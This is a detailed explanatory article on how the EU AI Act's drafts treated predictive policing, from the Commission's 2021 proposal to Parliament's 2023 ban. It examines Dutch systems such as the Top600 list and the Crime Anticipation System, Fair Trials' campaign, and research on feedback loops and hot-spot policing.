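# Fair Trials and the European Parliament's 2023 vote to ban predictive policing

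## Predictive policing and the Commission's 2021 proposal

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, for negotiations with the member states' governments. The position included a ban on AI systems that predict crime, but the vote did not make the ban law.

Predictive policing means using data analysis to forecast crime so that police or courts can act on the forecast. An individual prediction is a forecast that a particular person will offend or reoffend. A place-based prediction is a forecast that crime will occur in a particular area, such as a street or a square on a map. Scholars often discuss the two together. Jansen's *The Practice of Predictive Identification*, for example, describes systems that run statistics on police data to find "locations and individuals" matching a risk profile. EU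 lawmakers treated them separately, and much of the change from one draft of the AI Act to the next concerns this distinction. Dutch authorities have used both kinds and have published a good deal about how they work.

### A list of people and a map of squares

Amsterdam launched its Top600 programme in 2011 to reduce high impact crime, chiefly robbery, burglary and serious violence. The city explains how it selects people in the *Person-centred approach* entry of the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. Twice a year the police supply the names of people whose arrests pass certain thresholds, and the public prosecution service supplies convictions. On the main route, a person needs at least three arrests for high impact crime in five years, at least one suspicion of such a crime in the past two, and at least one appearance before the prosecution service over it. Someone aged 21 or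 over must also have three convictions in five years, at least one of them for high impact crime, while a younger person needs only one such conviction. Analysts compare the data sets and list the people who meet every criterion. A case director then manages each person's file, and a network of public bodies works to stop the offending and to keep younger siblings and children from being drawn in.

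The Top600 selection uses no statistical model. By the city's own account, it "consists only of adding up" records and comparing the totals. Listing people implies an expectation that they will offend again, but nobody calculated a probability, so it is arguable whether the Top600 counts as predictive policing. PILP (2022), a Dutch human rights litigation group, calls it a "predictive identification programme" because the city uses the records to pick out people it considers at risk and then intervenes in their lives. The history of the thresholds counts against that label. WODC (2023), the research institute of the Dutch justice ministry, found that almost 1,200 people met the first, broader criteria in 2011, and that the programme narrowed the criteria to keep only the most serious offenders.

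The Top400, the companion list for people aged 12 to 23, relies more on forecasting. A young person could be put on it without a criminal conviction, according to *Fighting for algorithmic justice* (2026) by Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group that worked with people on the list. One or two arrests meet the police criteria, but the person must also meet at least three "care" criteria, which include truancy reports, repeated changes of school and involvement in a domestic violence incident. In February 2025, Amsterdam announced that it would change and rename the Top600, with a new method due in 2026, according to NL Times' *Amsterdam changes approach against Top 600 repeat offenders* (2025).

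RTI-G, a tool that scored people on how likely they were to become violent, is the better Dutch example of individual prediction in the strict sense. Police used it from 2015. Until mid-2017 it consistently gave people of Antillean, Moroccan or Somali background higher scores than others, according to an investigation by the news site Follow the Money, summarised in Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Police cease using algorithm that predicts future violent behaviour*. DutchNews' *Police to stop using algorithm to predict violent behaviour* (2023) reported that people whom police selected with the tool could face more frequent arrests and body searches and the confiscation of cash and expensive goods, and that social workers might approach their brothers and sisters. It also reported that the police dropped RTI-G in the week of the investigation.

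The Crime Anticipation System, or CAS, made place-based predictions. Willems, a data miner for the Amsterdam police, explained the early version to outsiders in *CAS*, a set of slides from 2014. The software divided the city into squares of 125 by 125 metres and discarded the empty ones, such as pasture and open water, which left about 11,500. For each square, it used the crime history of the square and its neighbours, official statistics on the residents, the businesses present, and the distances to the nearest motorway exit and the nearest known offenders. A neural network fitted to three years of these records then gave every square a risk score for the coming two weeks.

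Willems included a simplified burglary model. An average square had a 1.4 percent chance of a burglary in the next two weeks. If the last burglary there was less than three months old, the chance rose to 4.7 percent. If the ten nearest known burglars also lived within 400 metres on average, it rose to 6.1 percent, and a burglary in the past four weeks raised it to 7.2 percent. Even at that level, a square would have no burglary in about thirteen of every fourteen two-week periods. In one fortnight of early 2014, the coloured squares on the map covered 3 percent of the area and contained 45 of the city's 218 burglaries, or 21 percent. That is far better than colouring squares at random, but the slides don't compare the map with the hot-spot maps that police analysts already drew, so the gain over ordinary practice is unclear.

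The police planned to take CAS nationwide by the end of 2017, according to DutchNews' *Dutch police to use data mining to predict burglary and muggings* (2017). The version described in the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* entry was simpler than the early one. For each square, it counted the incidents of a given type in or around the square over 12 weeks and the known suspects of that type of crime who lived nearby. It then used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to turn these counts into a probability. The police team received a map of squares and times with raised risk, and staff combined it with other police information to recommend where to send officers. The police phased the system out from 1 December 2025.

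Justice minister Van Weel later defended CAS in written answers to a member of the Dutch lower house (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)*, 2026). He wrote that the system gave a probability for an area, never for a person or a population group, but accepted that its results may have led to closer policing of particular neighbourhoods. His account of the data differs from the register's. He named crime reports from citizens and businesses, plus neighbourhood statistics until 2022, and did not mention the suspects living nearby. This difference bears directly on how the Commission's 2021 text would have treated the system.

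### How the EU makes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then each decide what they want to change. In Parliament, the members in charge of the file draft a report, committees amend it and vote on it, and the full chamber adopts the result as its negotiating position. Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache led this work on the AI Act as co-rapporteurs. In the Council, the government holding the rotating presidency circulates compromise texts until the member states agree on their own negotiating position, called the general approach. The first compromise text on the AI Act (Council of the European Union, 2021) went to national delegations in November 2021 and covered in full only the opening articles and three annexes.

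Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission then meet in trilogue, closed talks to settle a common text. That text becomes law only once Parliament and the Council have both adopted it. The AI Act is a regulation, so it would then apply directly across the EU, as the European Audiovisual Observatory noted when the proposal came out. The June 2023 vote falls in the middle of this sequence. Afterwards, the European Parliament (2023) published a long list of amendments at "first reading", with the Commission's wording beside Parliament's.

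### What the Commission proposed to ban

The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) on 21 April. The proposal rested mainly on the EU's power to regulate the internal market, and its design resembles product safety law. The rules would be stricter for uses of AI that might do more harm. Article 5 would ban a few uses outright as prohibited practices. High-risk systems, whose uses are listed mainly in Annex III, would be allowed on the market if they met set requirements. Most other systems would have no new duties, apart from transparency rules for systems such as chatbots and deepfakes.

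Article 5 of the proposal contained four prohibited practices:

- AI that uses subliminal techniques to distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause physical or psychological harm
- AI that exploits the age or disability of a specific group to distort behaviour with the same kind of harm
- social scoring by or for public authorities, where a rating of people's trustworthiness leads to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context
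- "real-time" remote biometric identification by police in public places, such as live facial recognition, with exceptions for finding victims, averting imminent threats and tracing suspects of serious crimes

None of these bans prohibited predicting crime. Biometric identification only establishes who someone is. The ban on social scoring came closest, since it covered ratings based on "known or predicted" personal characteristics. A lawyer could have tried to use it against the Top400, which places children on a crime prevention list partly because of records about their schooling. But this would have been difficult because the Commission had listed assessments of a person's risk of offending as a permitted use elsewhere in the same proposal.

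### The law enforcement entries in Annex III

That permission sits in point 6 of Annex III, which covers AI for law enforcement authorities. Three of its seven entries matter most here.

Point 6(a) covered "individual risk assessments of natural persons" (people, as opposed to companies) only if they were meant to gauge "the risk of a natural person for offending or reoffending" or the risk to potential victims.

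Point 6(e) covered systems for "predicting the occurrence or reoccurrence of an actual or potential criminal offence". It applied where the prediction was "based on profiling of natural persons" or involved assessing the "personality traits and characteristics or past criminal behaviour" of people or groups. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.

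Point 6(g) covered "crime analytics regarding natural persons", which meant searching large and varied data sets "to identify unknown patterns or discover hidden relationships in the data".

RTI-G fits point 6(a) almost word for word. It is less clear whether the Top600 does. The proposal's broad definition of AI included statistical and logic-based methods as well as machine learning, but counting arrests against a threshold might still not have qualified. It was also unclear who was responsible for the system. When journalists asked about the two lists in 2021, the police referred them to the city council, and the council said the police were responsible, the Taipei Times (2021) reported. Point 6 applied to law enforcement authorities, defined as the police and any other body with legal powers to prevent crime, so the city could have argued that it was not one.

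The proposal required the provider of a high-risk system, meaning whoever develops it or has it developed under its own name, to manage risks throughout the system's life and use data that were relevant, representative, complete and free of errors. The provider also had to write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and give users clear instructions. The design had to let a human supervisor understand the output and disregard or reverse it. The system had to be accurate enough for its purpose, and the instructions had to state its accuracy figures. Before use, the system had to pass a conformity assessment, which checked that it met these requirements, and then be registered in an EU database.

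The conformity assessment was the proposal's main weakness on predictive policing. The Commission required an outside body only for remote biometric identification, and let providers assess the other systems in Annex III themselves. The register lists the Dutch police as the provider of CAS. A force that likewise built its own tool for scoring people would have certified its own work. The Commission acknowledged in a recital (one of the numbered paragraphs that explain an EU law's purpose) that poor systems might "single out people in a discriminatory or otherwise incorrect or unjust manner". Its remedy was better data, testing and documentation. These address the complaint that a forecast is inaccurate or biased, but do little to address the objection to police acting against a person over a crime that has not happened.

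### Maps built from crime reports

A map built only from past crime reports would have escaped even these duties. Point 6(a) covered only assessments of a person, and point 6(g) covered only analytics about persons. Point 6(e) looks wider because it mentions the past criminal behaviour of "groups", but it would not cover the map even if the residents of a street counted as a group, because a burglary report records what happened at an address, not what the people living around it have done. The map was therefore neither a prohibited practice nor a high-risk system, even if a force used it to decide where to send officers.

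It is less clear whether Annex III covered CAS. If the minister's description is complete, the later version of CAS used only crime reports and was not covered. If the register is right, the model also counted known suspects living near each square, and a critic could have argued that this assessed the past criminal behaviour of a group. The police could reasonably have replied that they had anonymised the data and that the score applied to the square. The 2021 wording does not settle the point. The proposal let the Commission add further law enforcement uses to Annex III later if they posed comparable risks, so the Commission could have made crime maps high-risk without a new law. Only Parliament and the Council could extend the bans in Article 5.

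Fair Trials, a criminal justice organisation that the Taipei Times described as a civil rights group with some EU funding, began calling for an outright ban on predictive policing in September 2021. It argued that police and courts in Europe were increasingly using technology to profile people and rate how likely they were to commit crimes.

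## The 2022 draft report: a ban on predictions about individuals

In June 2021, three months before Fair Trials called for a ban, the EU's two data protection authorities called for one in a joint opinion on the Commission's proposal. The authorities are the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions. They asked lawmakers to prohibit the systems in points 6(a) and 6(e) of Annex III, which score a person's risk of offending or predict crimes by profiling people. Their main reason was human dignity. They objected to a computer classifying people by their future behaviour regardless of their free will, and they expected police and judges to defer to the result.

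Fair Trials' report *Automating Injustice* (2021) examined AI and automated decision-making in European criminal justice. According to Fair Trials' *MEPs approve report opposing predictive AI*, the 2021 report described how algorithms had led police to watch, stop, question and even arrest people, including children. Fair Trials wanted a broader ban that would stop police and courts from using either technology to predict or profile criminal behaviour. Automated decision-making is a wider term than AI and could include a list compiled by counting arrests, like Amsterdam's Top600.

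### Parliament's resolution of October 2021

Parliament voted on the subject a month later, in a non-binding resolution on AI in criminal matters that was separate from the AI Act. Just before the vote, 40 civil society groups published an open letter against amendments that they believed would permit discriminatory predictive policing, Computer Weekly reported. Fair Trials and European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights organisations, both signed it. Members rejected the amendments and approved the resolution by 377 votes to 248.

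In it, members opposed police use of AI for "behavioural predictions on individuals or groups" based on past behaviour, group membership, location or similar characteristics. This does not seem to cover crime maps, even though it mentions location. Location is only one of the facts from which a system might predict behaviour, and the members were concerned with attempts "to identify people likely to commit a crime", which a map of burglary risk does not do. Members "opposed" these predictions, which is weaker than the ban they called for on AI that proposes judicial decisions.

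Petar Vitanov, the Bulgarian Social Democrat in charge of the resolution, drew on *Automating Injustice* in the 2021 debate. He told the chamber that these systems target individuals and profile them as criminal, with serious consequences, before they have done anything. EDRi's *Prohibit predictive policing and profiling AI systems in law enforcement* (2022), a paper of proposed amendments that Fair Trials helped to draft the following May, contains nearly the same sentence. The main difference is that the paper refers to "individuals, groups and locations", and Vitanov only to "individuals". Brando Benifei, who later became co-rapporteur, also argued in the debate that predictive techniques undermine the presumption of innocence and lack evidence of accuracy.

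Two weeks after the vote, however, members backed a wider mandate that would let Europol, the EU's police agency, develop AI tools for policing, according to Computer Weekly's *EU lawmakers propose limited ban on predictive policing systems*. On 1 March 2022, Fair Trials, EDRi and 43 other organisations jointly asked EU lawmakers to put a ban in the AI Act itself. They argued that predictive systems do the most harm to the most marginalised people and reinforce structural discrimination. By the time the co-rapporteurs' draft came out, some members of Parliament's legal affairs committee had also proposed bans, according to Fair Trials' *Leading European Parliament figures agree to ban predictive policing and justice AI*.

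### Amendment 76

Benifei and Tudorache's *Draft report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament*, dated 20 April 2022, proposed adding predictive policing to the prohibited practices. Amendment 76 would have added point (ca) to Article 5(1), a ban without exceptions on selling, putting into service or using AI "for making individual risk assessments of natural persons" to gauge their risk of offending or reoffending. The ban also covered systems for predicting an offence "based on profiling of a natural person", or on assessing the personality traits, characteristics or past criminal behaviour of people or groups.

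The co-rapporteurs justified the ban on the grounds that predictive policing violates human dignity and the presumption of innocence, and carries a particular risk of discrimination. The data protection authorities had already raised dignity and the presumption of innocence, and Fair Trials and Vitanov had pressed the point about discrimination. Both are objections to forecasting itself, whereas the Commission's remedy was better data and testing.

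Most of the ban's wording came from the Commission. Amendments 293 and 294 deleted points 6(a) and 6(e) from the high-risk list, with a note that predictive policing was now in Article 5. The co-rapporteurs therefore moved these entries to the list of bans, but also changed them.

Amendment 76 was not limited to law enforcement authorities, as the Annex III entries were, so a city council running a scoring tool could not have avoided the ban by arguing that it was not a police body. A new recital, 17a, made this slightly less clear because it described systems used "by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf", but a court would be unlikely to let a recital narrow an article whose wording was clear.

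Point 6(a) had also covered assessments of the risk to potential victims. Amendment 76 left these out of the ban, and Amendment 293 removed them from the high-risk list by deleting the whole of 6(a). A tool that estimates whether a victim of domestic abuse will be attacked again would have been banned if the estimate counted as a forecast that the abuser would reoffend. Otherwise, it might have been subject to no specific duties. The co-rapporteurs did not discuss this, and it looks more like an oversight than a policy.

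The draft report would still have allowed police some related uses of AI. Benifei and Tudorache left profiling during the detection, investigation or prosecution of crimes on the high-risk list, along with crime analytics about people. Investigators could, for example, have used AI to search large data sets for hidden links between suspects.

### Why the ban left out places

The first half of Amendment 76 concerned "individual risk assessments of natural persons", so it did not cover crime maps, which assess grid squares rather than people. The second half, on predicting an offence, kept the test from point 6(e). A map built only from burglary reports did not meet that test, as it had not under the Commission's text. Recital 17a supported this reading because it described the practice to be banned as predicting the probability of "a natural person to offend or to reoffend".

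The Crime Anticipation System (CAS), the Dutch police's map of squares, is a harder case, because its model may have counted known suspects living nearby. As with point 6(e), a lawyer could have argued that this assessed the past criminal behaviour of a group, in which case the draft would have banned CAS. Another lawyer could have replied that "individual risk assessments" applied to the entire clause, so that predicting an offence was only another purpose for which someone might assess a person. The grammar allows both readings. On the second, CAS would have escaped the ban, and it probably would not have counted as high-risk either, because the entry most likely to cover it, 6(e), was gone. The draft could therefore have placed fewer requirements on the use of CAS than the Commission's proposal did.

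When Benifei and Tudorache justified the amendment, they did not explain why it left out predictions about places. They wrote that the draft contained the points on which they "could easily agree", and they had left out facial recognition because they could not agree on it. Place-based prediction may have been another point of disagreement, but it is just as likely that the ban covered only predictions about people because they copied wording that was about people.

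Campaigners immediately objected that the ban left out predictions about places. In EDRi's *The European Parliament must go further to empower people*, published on 21 April, policy adviser Sarah Chander called the ban "a landmark step" but warned that place-based systems could worsen discriminatory policing of racialised and poor communities. In Fair Trials' *European Parliament committees support ban on predictive policing and criminal justice AI*, legal officer Griff Ferris likewise objected that systems aimed at areas "have the same effect". The international digital rights group Access Now welcomed a "partial ban" in *EU Parliament’s draft of AI Act*, but criticised the omission of predictions about locations and groups. Its criticism about groups was only partly right, since Amendment 76 did mention their past criminal behaviour.

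EDRi wrote that the negotiators had "agreed to enable" neighbourhood predictions. This is an overstatement, because leaving a practice out of Article 5 does not authorise it. AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society reacts to EP AI Act draft Report*, a joint analysis by several of the same groups, says more cautiously that the ban would "arguably" not include place-based systems. That is the better reading, given the ambiguity over maps like CAS.

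The draft was also only the co-rapporteurs' proposal. Fair Trials announced that the two committees in charge had backed a ban, but neither had voted. At the committees' debate on 11 May, Tudorache was still asking colleagues to support it, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’*.

### The amendments of June 2022

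Members of the committees then tabled their own changes, some 3,000 in all, which they debated on 30 June, as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments* reported. Benifei was among those who tried to widen the ban he had just co-written. Parltrack's *Activities of Brando Benifei related to 2021/0106(COD)*, a record kept by a website that tracks Parliament's work, lists three relevant amendments under his name:

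- Amendment 440, a recital calling for a ban on crime predictions based on profiling "groups or locations"
- Amendment 442, a recital that inserted "or place-based" into the draft's recital 17a
- Amendment 1222, which made the same insertion in Article 5, so that the ban would cover "individual or place-based risk assessments of natural persons"

Amendment 1222 was the only one of the three that could have prohibited anything, and it was poorly drafted. It is unclear what a place-based assessment of a natural person would be. It might be a score that counts someone's postcode against them, but a burglary map is not an assessment of a person, and the rest of the clause still required profiling or an assessment of people's traits or criminal past. Police could therefore have argued that such maps remained legal, although the recitals would have supported the opposite reading by showing what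 lawmakers meant. Amendment 440 was much clearer about locations, but Benifei's Article 5 text contained nothing equivalent.

Samira Rafaela, a Dutch liberal, signed a simpler and much wider ban. Amendment 1290, listed in Parltrack's *Activities of Samira Rafaela related to 2021/0106(COD)*, would have barred police and criminal justice authorities from using "predictive, profiling and risk assessment AI systems". The same phrase appears in the paper that Fair Trials and EDRi had helped to write a month earlier. Her accompanying recital, Amendment 441, shares another phrase with the paper, about data "reflective of historical, systemic, institutional and societal discrimination". The shared wording is good evidence that the campaigners' text entered the formal procedure. Rafaela also signed amendments 443 and 1223, which repeated the co-rapporteurs' narrower ban unchanged, so she may have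 been willing to accept that instead.

Amendment 1290 would have covered maps, because it didn't require the prediction to be about a person. It would also have covered much else, including the use of AI to profile a fraud suspect's finances, since that is profiling in law enforcement even if nobody is forecasting a crime. But it would have banned only use, while Amendment 76 would also have banned sale. The position Parliament adopted in 2023 used neither member's wording and referred instead to risk assessments of "natural persons or groups thereof", as quoted in Fair Trials' *EU Parliament votes for landmark ban*.

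### The argument for banning crime maps

Campaigners against place-based prediction argued that police records show where police have patrolled as well as where crime happens, so a forecast built on these records sends patrols back to the same places. Residents there, they said, then face more surveillance, stops, searches and fines. EDRi and its partners therefore concluded that no safeguard short of a ban would be enough.

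The first premise is true of some crimes but much weaker for others. Police mostly find drug offences by looking for them, so the records reflect where they patrol. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac ran a published crime-prediction algorithm on drug offences recorded by police in Oakland, California. It would have led police to target Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although survey-based estimates of drug use were similar for both groups. Burglary records depend less on patrols because victims usually report burglaries themselves, often to claim insurance. Reporting can also be skewed, but if people in heavily policed districts distrust the police and report less, a map will underestimate crime there.

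To illustrate the second premise, suppose two districts have equal crime, but police have recorded 60 offences in one and 40 in the other. If police send every patrol to the district with more recorded offences, and only patrols add to the records, the next hundred recorded offences will all be in the first district. It will then have 160 of the 200, so the split will have gone from 60–40 to 80–20 with no change in actual crime. If police instead divide patrols in proportion to the records, and find offences in proportion to the patrols, the split stays at 60–40 on average, so the error persists but doesn't grow.

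If residents supply half of the new records and report equally in both districts, proportional patrols bring the split of records back towards 50–50, whereas sending every patrol to one district moves it towards 75–25. The danger depends on where the data come from and how rigidly police follow the forecast.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modelled this mechanism mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018). They found that residents' reports weaken the loop without removing it. They also proposed a correction that gives less weight to offences discovered where police were already likely to be. This correction counts against EDRi's claim that no safeguard could work, at least for the feedback loop.

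The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, which advises the EU institutions, ran its own simulation in *Bias in algorithms* (2022). A model allocated patrols between neighbourhoods, and the agency then retrained it on the resulting crime records. Runaway feedback loops formed easily. Their strength depended on how many victims reported crimes, how easily police detected crimes and how much weight the model's output received. Some technical adjustments slowed the loops. Because the data were artificial, the simulation demonstrated a risk but did not measure what any European police force had done. The report came out in December, too late to inform the amendments that members had tabled in June but well before the 2023 vote.

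Field evidence is more favourable to the maps. In *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (2015), Mohler, Short and colleagues compared an algorithm with police crime analysts in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. In the Los Angeles patrol trial, officers received a map each day from either the algorithm or an analyst, chosen at random. The maps marked squares about 150 metres wide, and the target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Across the two sites, the algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the analysts. Patrols that used the algorithm's maps reduced crime by an average of 7.4 percent, while those that used the analysts' maps had no significant effect. The Amsterdam police's early figures for CAS lacked this comparison with ordinary practice. Two of the researchers, Mohler and Brantingham, had co-founded PredPol, which sold such software,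 and this is a reason to seek independent replication.

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler later examined arrests during the Los Angeles trial. The share of arrests from each racial or ethnic group did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Officers made more arrests in the squares the algorithm chose, but this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the higher crime there.

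This is evidence against the claim that the software made arrests more discriminatory, but it doesn't show that arrests were fair to begin with. The analysts worked from police records, so any bias in those records could have affected both sets of maps equally. The two methods also alternated in the same districts, so a slow feedback loop caused by one would have shown up in the data for the other. Arrest figures also leave out some of what residents complain about, since most stops and searches don't end in an arrest.

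One argument for allowing place-based tools is that police have to patrol somewhere. Without software, they will choose by habit, by an analyst's judgement or by looking at last month's crimes, all of which draw on the same records. Concentrating patrols on the worst places also seems to reduce crime. Braga, Turchan and colleagues reviewed 65 studies in *Hot spots policing and crime reduction* (2019) and found modest falls in crime, with little sign that it moved to nearby areas. People in high-crime districts are often the victims, so they have an interest in patrols as well as in being left alone. A map also names nobody, so it doesn't lead police to open a file on a child or visit a sibling.

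The campaigners had one argument that doesn't depend on feedback loops. AlgorithmWatch's analysis says that place-based systems challenge the presumption of innocence "on a collective basis". This argument is weak when a forecast only sends a patrol car down a street, because nobody has been accused of anything. It is serious when an officer treats someone's presence in a coloured square on the map as grounds to stop and search them, because the officer then suspects a person based on a forecast about a place. Lawmakers could have dealt with that directly by forbidding police to use a forecast as grounds for a stop, while still letting them use the map to plan patrols.

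## The 2023 text: the extension to places and the votes

Parliament did not write a rule of that kind. In April 2023 its political groups agreed to keep the co-rapporteurs' outright ban on predicting crime and to widen it. Benifei and Tudorache's *Report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament* (2023), dated 22 May, contains the result as Amendment 224, which would have added point (da) to Article 5(1). Most of the wording still came from the 2022 draft, and so from the Commission's high-risk list, but three phrases had changed:

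| 2022 draft (Amendment 76) | 2023 text (Amendment 224) |
|---|---|
| "individual risk assessments of natural persons" | "risk assessments of natural persons or groups thereof" |
| predicting a "criminal offence" | predicting a "criminal or administrative offence" |
| assessing "personality traits and characteristics" | the same, "including the person's location" |

Like the draft, Amendment 224 would have banned everyone, not only the police, from selling or using these systems, with no exceptions. In the same set of amendments, the European Parliament extended the AI Act to EU-based companies that sell prohibited systems outside the Union. This was apparently meant to stop European firms from building tools that score people and selling them only to police forces abroad.

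### How the groups agreed the changes

The groups reached a deal on 27 April after months of talks, according to Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act*. Every group had to support the compromise and none could table alternative amendments, though the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) kept a partial exception for biometric identification. The hard bargaining Euractiv described was about bans other than the one on predictive policing. The EPP blocked a proposed ban on using AI to monitor private communications, and in return accepted limits on running facial recognition over recorded footage.

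Euractiv gave a reason for only one of the changes to the crime prediction ban. Members added administrative offences because of the Dutch child benefit scandal, in which authorities relying on a flawed algorithm wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud.

It is less clear who asked for the words about groups and location. Benifei had tried to add "place-based" assessments in June 2022. Fair Trials' *Key EU Parliament votes tomorrow on major AI law including landmark ban* quotes Birgit Sippel, a German Social Democrat on the civil liberties committee, objecting to police using AI to identify "areas and people likely to commit a crime". Parliament's 2021 resolution had used almost the same phrase, but without "areas". "The person's location" may have been a compromise between members who wanted to cover places and members who did not, but this is a guess from the wording.

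Fair Trials' supporters may not have noticed the extension to administrative offences. After the committee vote, Fair Trials published what it called the full text of the prohibition in *EU Parliament votes for landmark ban on “discriminatory and unjust” predictive policing*, but without the words "or administrative". It published the same version again in June. Euractiv had reported the extension in April, and the committee report of 22 May contains the missing words, so the groups had almost certainly agreed on them before the committees voted. Fair Trials had probably copied an earlier draft of the compromise.

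### Lists of people

Both the 2022 draft and the 2023 text would clearly have banned RTI-G, the tool Dutch police used to score people on how likely they were to become violent.

The words about groups matter for a tool that rates several people together. Suppose police software gave a single score to a family with two convicted sons, and officers then treated the third son as a likely offender. The police could have argued that the 2022 draft did not cover this score because it was not an "individual" risk assessment. The 2023 text rules out that argument by covering assessments of groups when their purpose is to judge whether a particular person will offend.

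Amsterdam's Top600 may not have counted as AI, which would have put it outside the ban for a different reason. Parliament removed the Commission's list of AI techniques, which had included statistical methods, and defined AI as a "machine-based system" that has some autonomy and generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Under one recital, the definition was to be based on characteristics such as "learning, reasoning or modelling capabilities", which separate AI from simpler software. A program that only adds up arrests does not learn or model anything. According to another recital, simpler techniques such as decision trees could also cause problems, particularly in combination with machine learning, but this is weak support for treating a tally of arrests as AI.

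Fair Trials listed a wider definition of AI among the changes it welcomed, but for lists like Amsterdam's, the new definition was probably narrower than the Commission's. Computer Weekly's *MEPs vote in raft of amendments to EU AI Act* reports that CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, also liked the definition because it followed the OECD's. Fair Trials had asked in 2021 for a ban that covered automated decision-making as well as AI, and Parliament's text did not go that far.

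### Crime maps

The European Parliament's press release *AI Act*, published after the committee vote, described the banned systems as predictive policing "based on profiling, location or past criminal behaviour". Computer Weekly reported a "complete ban" that included place-based profiling, which the earlier draft had omitted. A reader of either would conclude that Parliament wanted to ban maps of burglary risk.

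The article itself does not support this. It gives "the person's location" as one example of a person's traits and characteristics. The press release omitted "the person's", which makes the ban look much wider than it was.

A map built only from crime reports would therefore have remained legal, as under the 2022 draft. A burglary report records the location of the burgled house, and the police often don't know who the burglar was or where he lives.

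The best counterargument is that the words about location would have had little effect unless they covered places. Parliament adopted the definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which already includes using personal data to analyse or predict someone's "location or movements". That definition would also cover a score that counted a person's postcode against them. The 2022 draft had therefore already banned most systems that judge people by where they live or go. Lawyers usually assume that legislators add words for a reason, and the obvious reason here is to cover places.

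But legislators also add words to remove doubt, and Parliament could have used Benifei's clearer terms, "place-based" assessments and "locations". Neither term appears in Amendment 224 or the accompanying recital 26a. A court comparing the drafts would probably conclude that the groups had considered banning crime maps but settled on a narrower ban.

The ban would still have covered some maps, depending on the data. If the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) did count known suspects living near each square, it used particular people's home addresses and what the police suspected them of. That data fits "the person's location" far better than a burglary report does. The police could also no longer have cited the word "individual" to argue that the whole clause concerned scores for single people. Amendment 224 would probably have banned this version of CAS, though this is arguable. A version that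 used only crime reports would have remained legal. The neighbourhood statistics that CAS used until 2022 are a harder case, because they describe the characteristics of a group of people who share a location.

A police force could therefore have complied by deleting one variable, the suspects' addresses, and its map might not have changed much. In the simplified burglary model that the Amsterdam police presented in 2014, a recent burglary raised a square's risk much more than having known burglars nearby did. Deleting the addresses would also have done nothing about the bias in crime records, which was the campaigners' main complaint.

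Fair Trials seems to have thought that the 2023 text covered geographic systems. In *Partial ban on predictive policing included in final EU AI Act*, it later called the final ban "significantly weaker" than Parliament's version and complained that the ban left out those systems.

### A welfare-fraud score

A benefits agency might use AI to score claimants on how likely they are to commit fraud, then investigate those with the highest scores. The 2022 draft would have banned this where benefit fraud was a crime, but not where national law punished it only with administrative penalties. Amendment 224 closed this gap, and recital 26a named fraud prediction among the systems to be prohibited.

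The agency could have defended itself with the same recital, which described the banned systems as those used "by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf". A benefits agency is usually not a law enforcement authority. But the article had no such limit, and a court would have had good grounds to follow it. The reason for the extension also counts against the agency, because the Dutch authority that wrongly pursued families over child benefits was the tax administration, not the police. The agency might have done better to argue that its software only estimated whether a claim contained a mistake, since an honest mistake is not an offence.

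Read literally, the article would have banned a bank's software for catching card fraud if the software profiled customers, because card fraud is a crime and the ban was not limited to public bodies. It would also have stopped a tax office from using AI to profile self-employed people and choose whom to audit for suspected evasion. Given the Dutch scandal, members may have wanted to stop the tax office, but they are very unlikely to have wanted to ban the bank's software. An explicit exception would have been safer than relying on a recital.

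### The committee vote

The internal market and civil liberties committees, which were jointly in charge of the AI Act, voted on 11 May. Parliament announced 84 votes in favour, 7 against and 12 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) lists only 83 members in favour, and the committee report also gives 83. The list of names is the better evidence, and the discrepancy did not affect the result.

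All 23 Social Democrats and all 11 Greens voted for the text, as did 26 of the 29 EPP members and 14 of the 17 members of the liberal Renew group. No members of The Left voted for it, while four voted against and two abstained. The other three votes against came from two EPP members and one member of the conservative ECR group. Four members of the far-right Identity and Democracy group voted in favour and five abstained.

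Agence Europe's *MEPs ready to negotiate on artificial intelligence framework with EU Council* noted that The Left was the only group not to support the text, but gave no reason. The group may have found the text too lenient, as campaigners did on some points, but this is speculation. The vote covered more than 700 amendments on subjects ranging from chatbots to medical devices, so a member's vote is not evidence of their view on predicting crime.

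The committees voted separately on the ban on biometric identification, which the EPP opposed. Agence Europe reported that it passed by 58 votes to 10 with 36 abstentions. The day before, Fair Trials had urged members to vote for "CA 11", the compromise amendment containing the crime prediction ban, so that amendment may have had its own vote too. Neither Agence Europe nor Parliament's press release mentioned one. The roll-call sheet covers only the final vote, so it doesn't settle the question.

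### Reactions to the committee vote

Griff Ferris of Fair Trials called the vote "a landmark result" and said the ban would protect people from discriminatory systems. Fair Trials told readers that members had voted on "the final text" of the AI Act. The text was not even Parliament's final position, which still needed a vote of the full chamber, as Fair Trials explained further down the same page. Fair Trials also understated the ban's scope, describing it as covering systems used by law enforcement and criminal justice authorities when the article in Parliament's text covered more than that.

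Ferris was more cautious when he spoke to Computer Weekly. He called the national security exemption "a huge potential loophole" that would undermine the Act's other protections, because governments regard policing, criminal justice and migration as matters of national security. If he was right, a government could have kept a banned scoring tool by moving it to a security service or describing its purpose differently.

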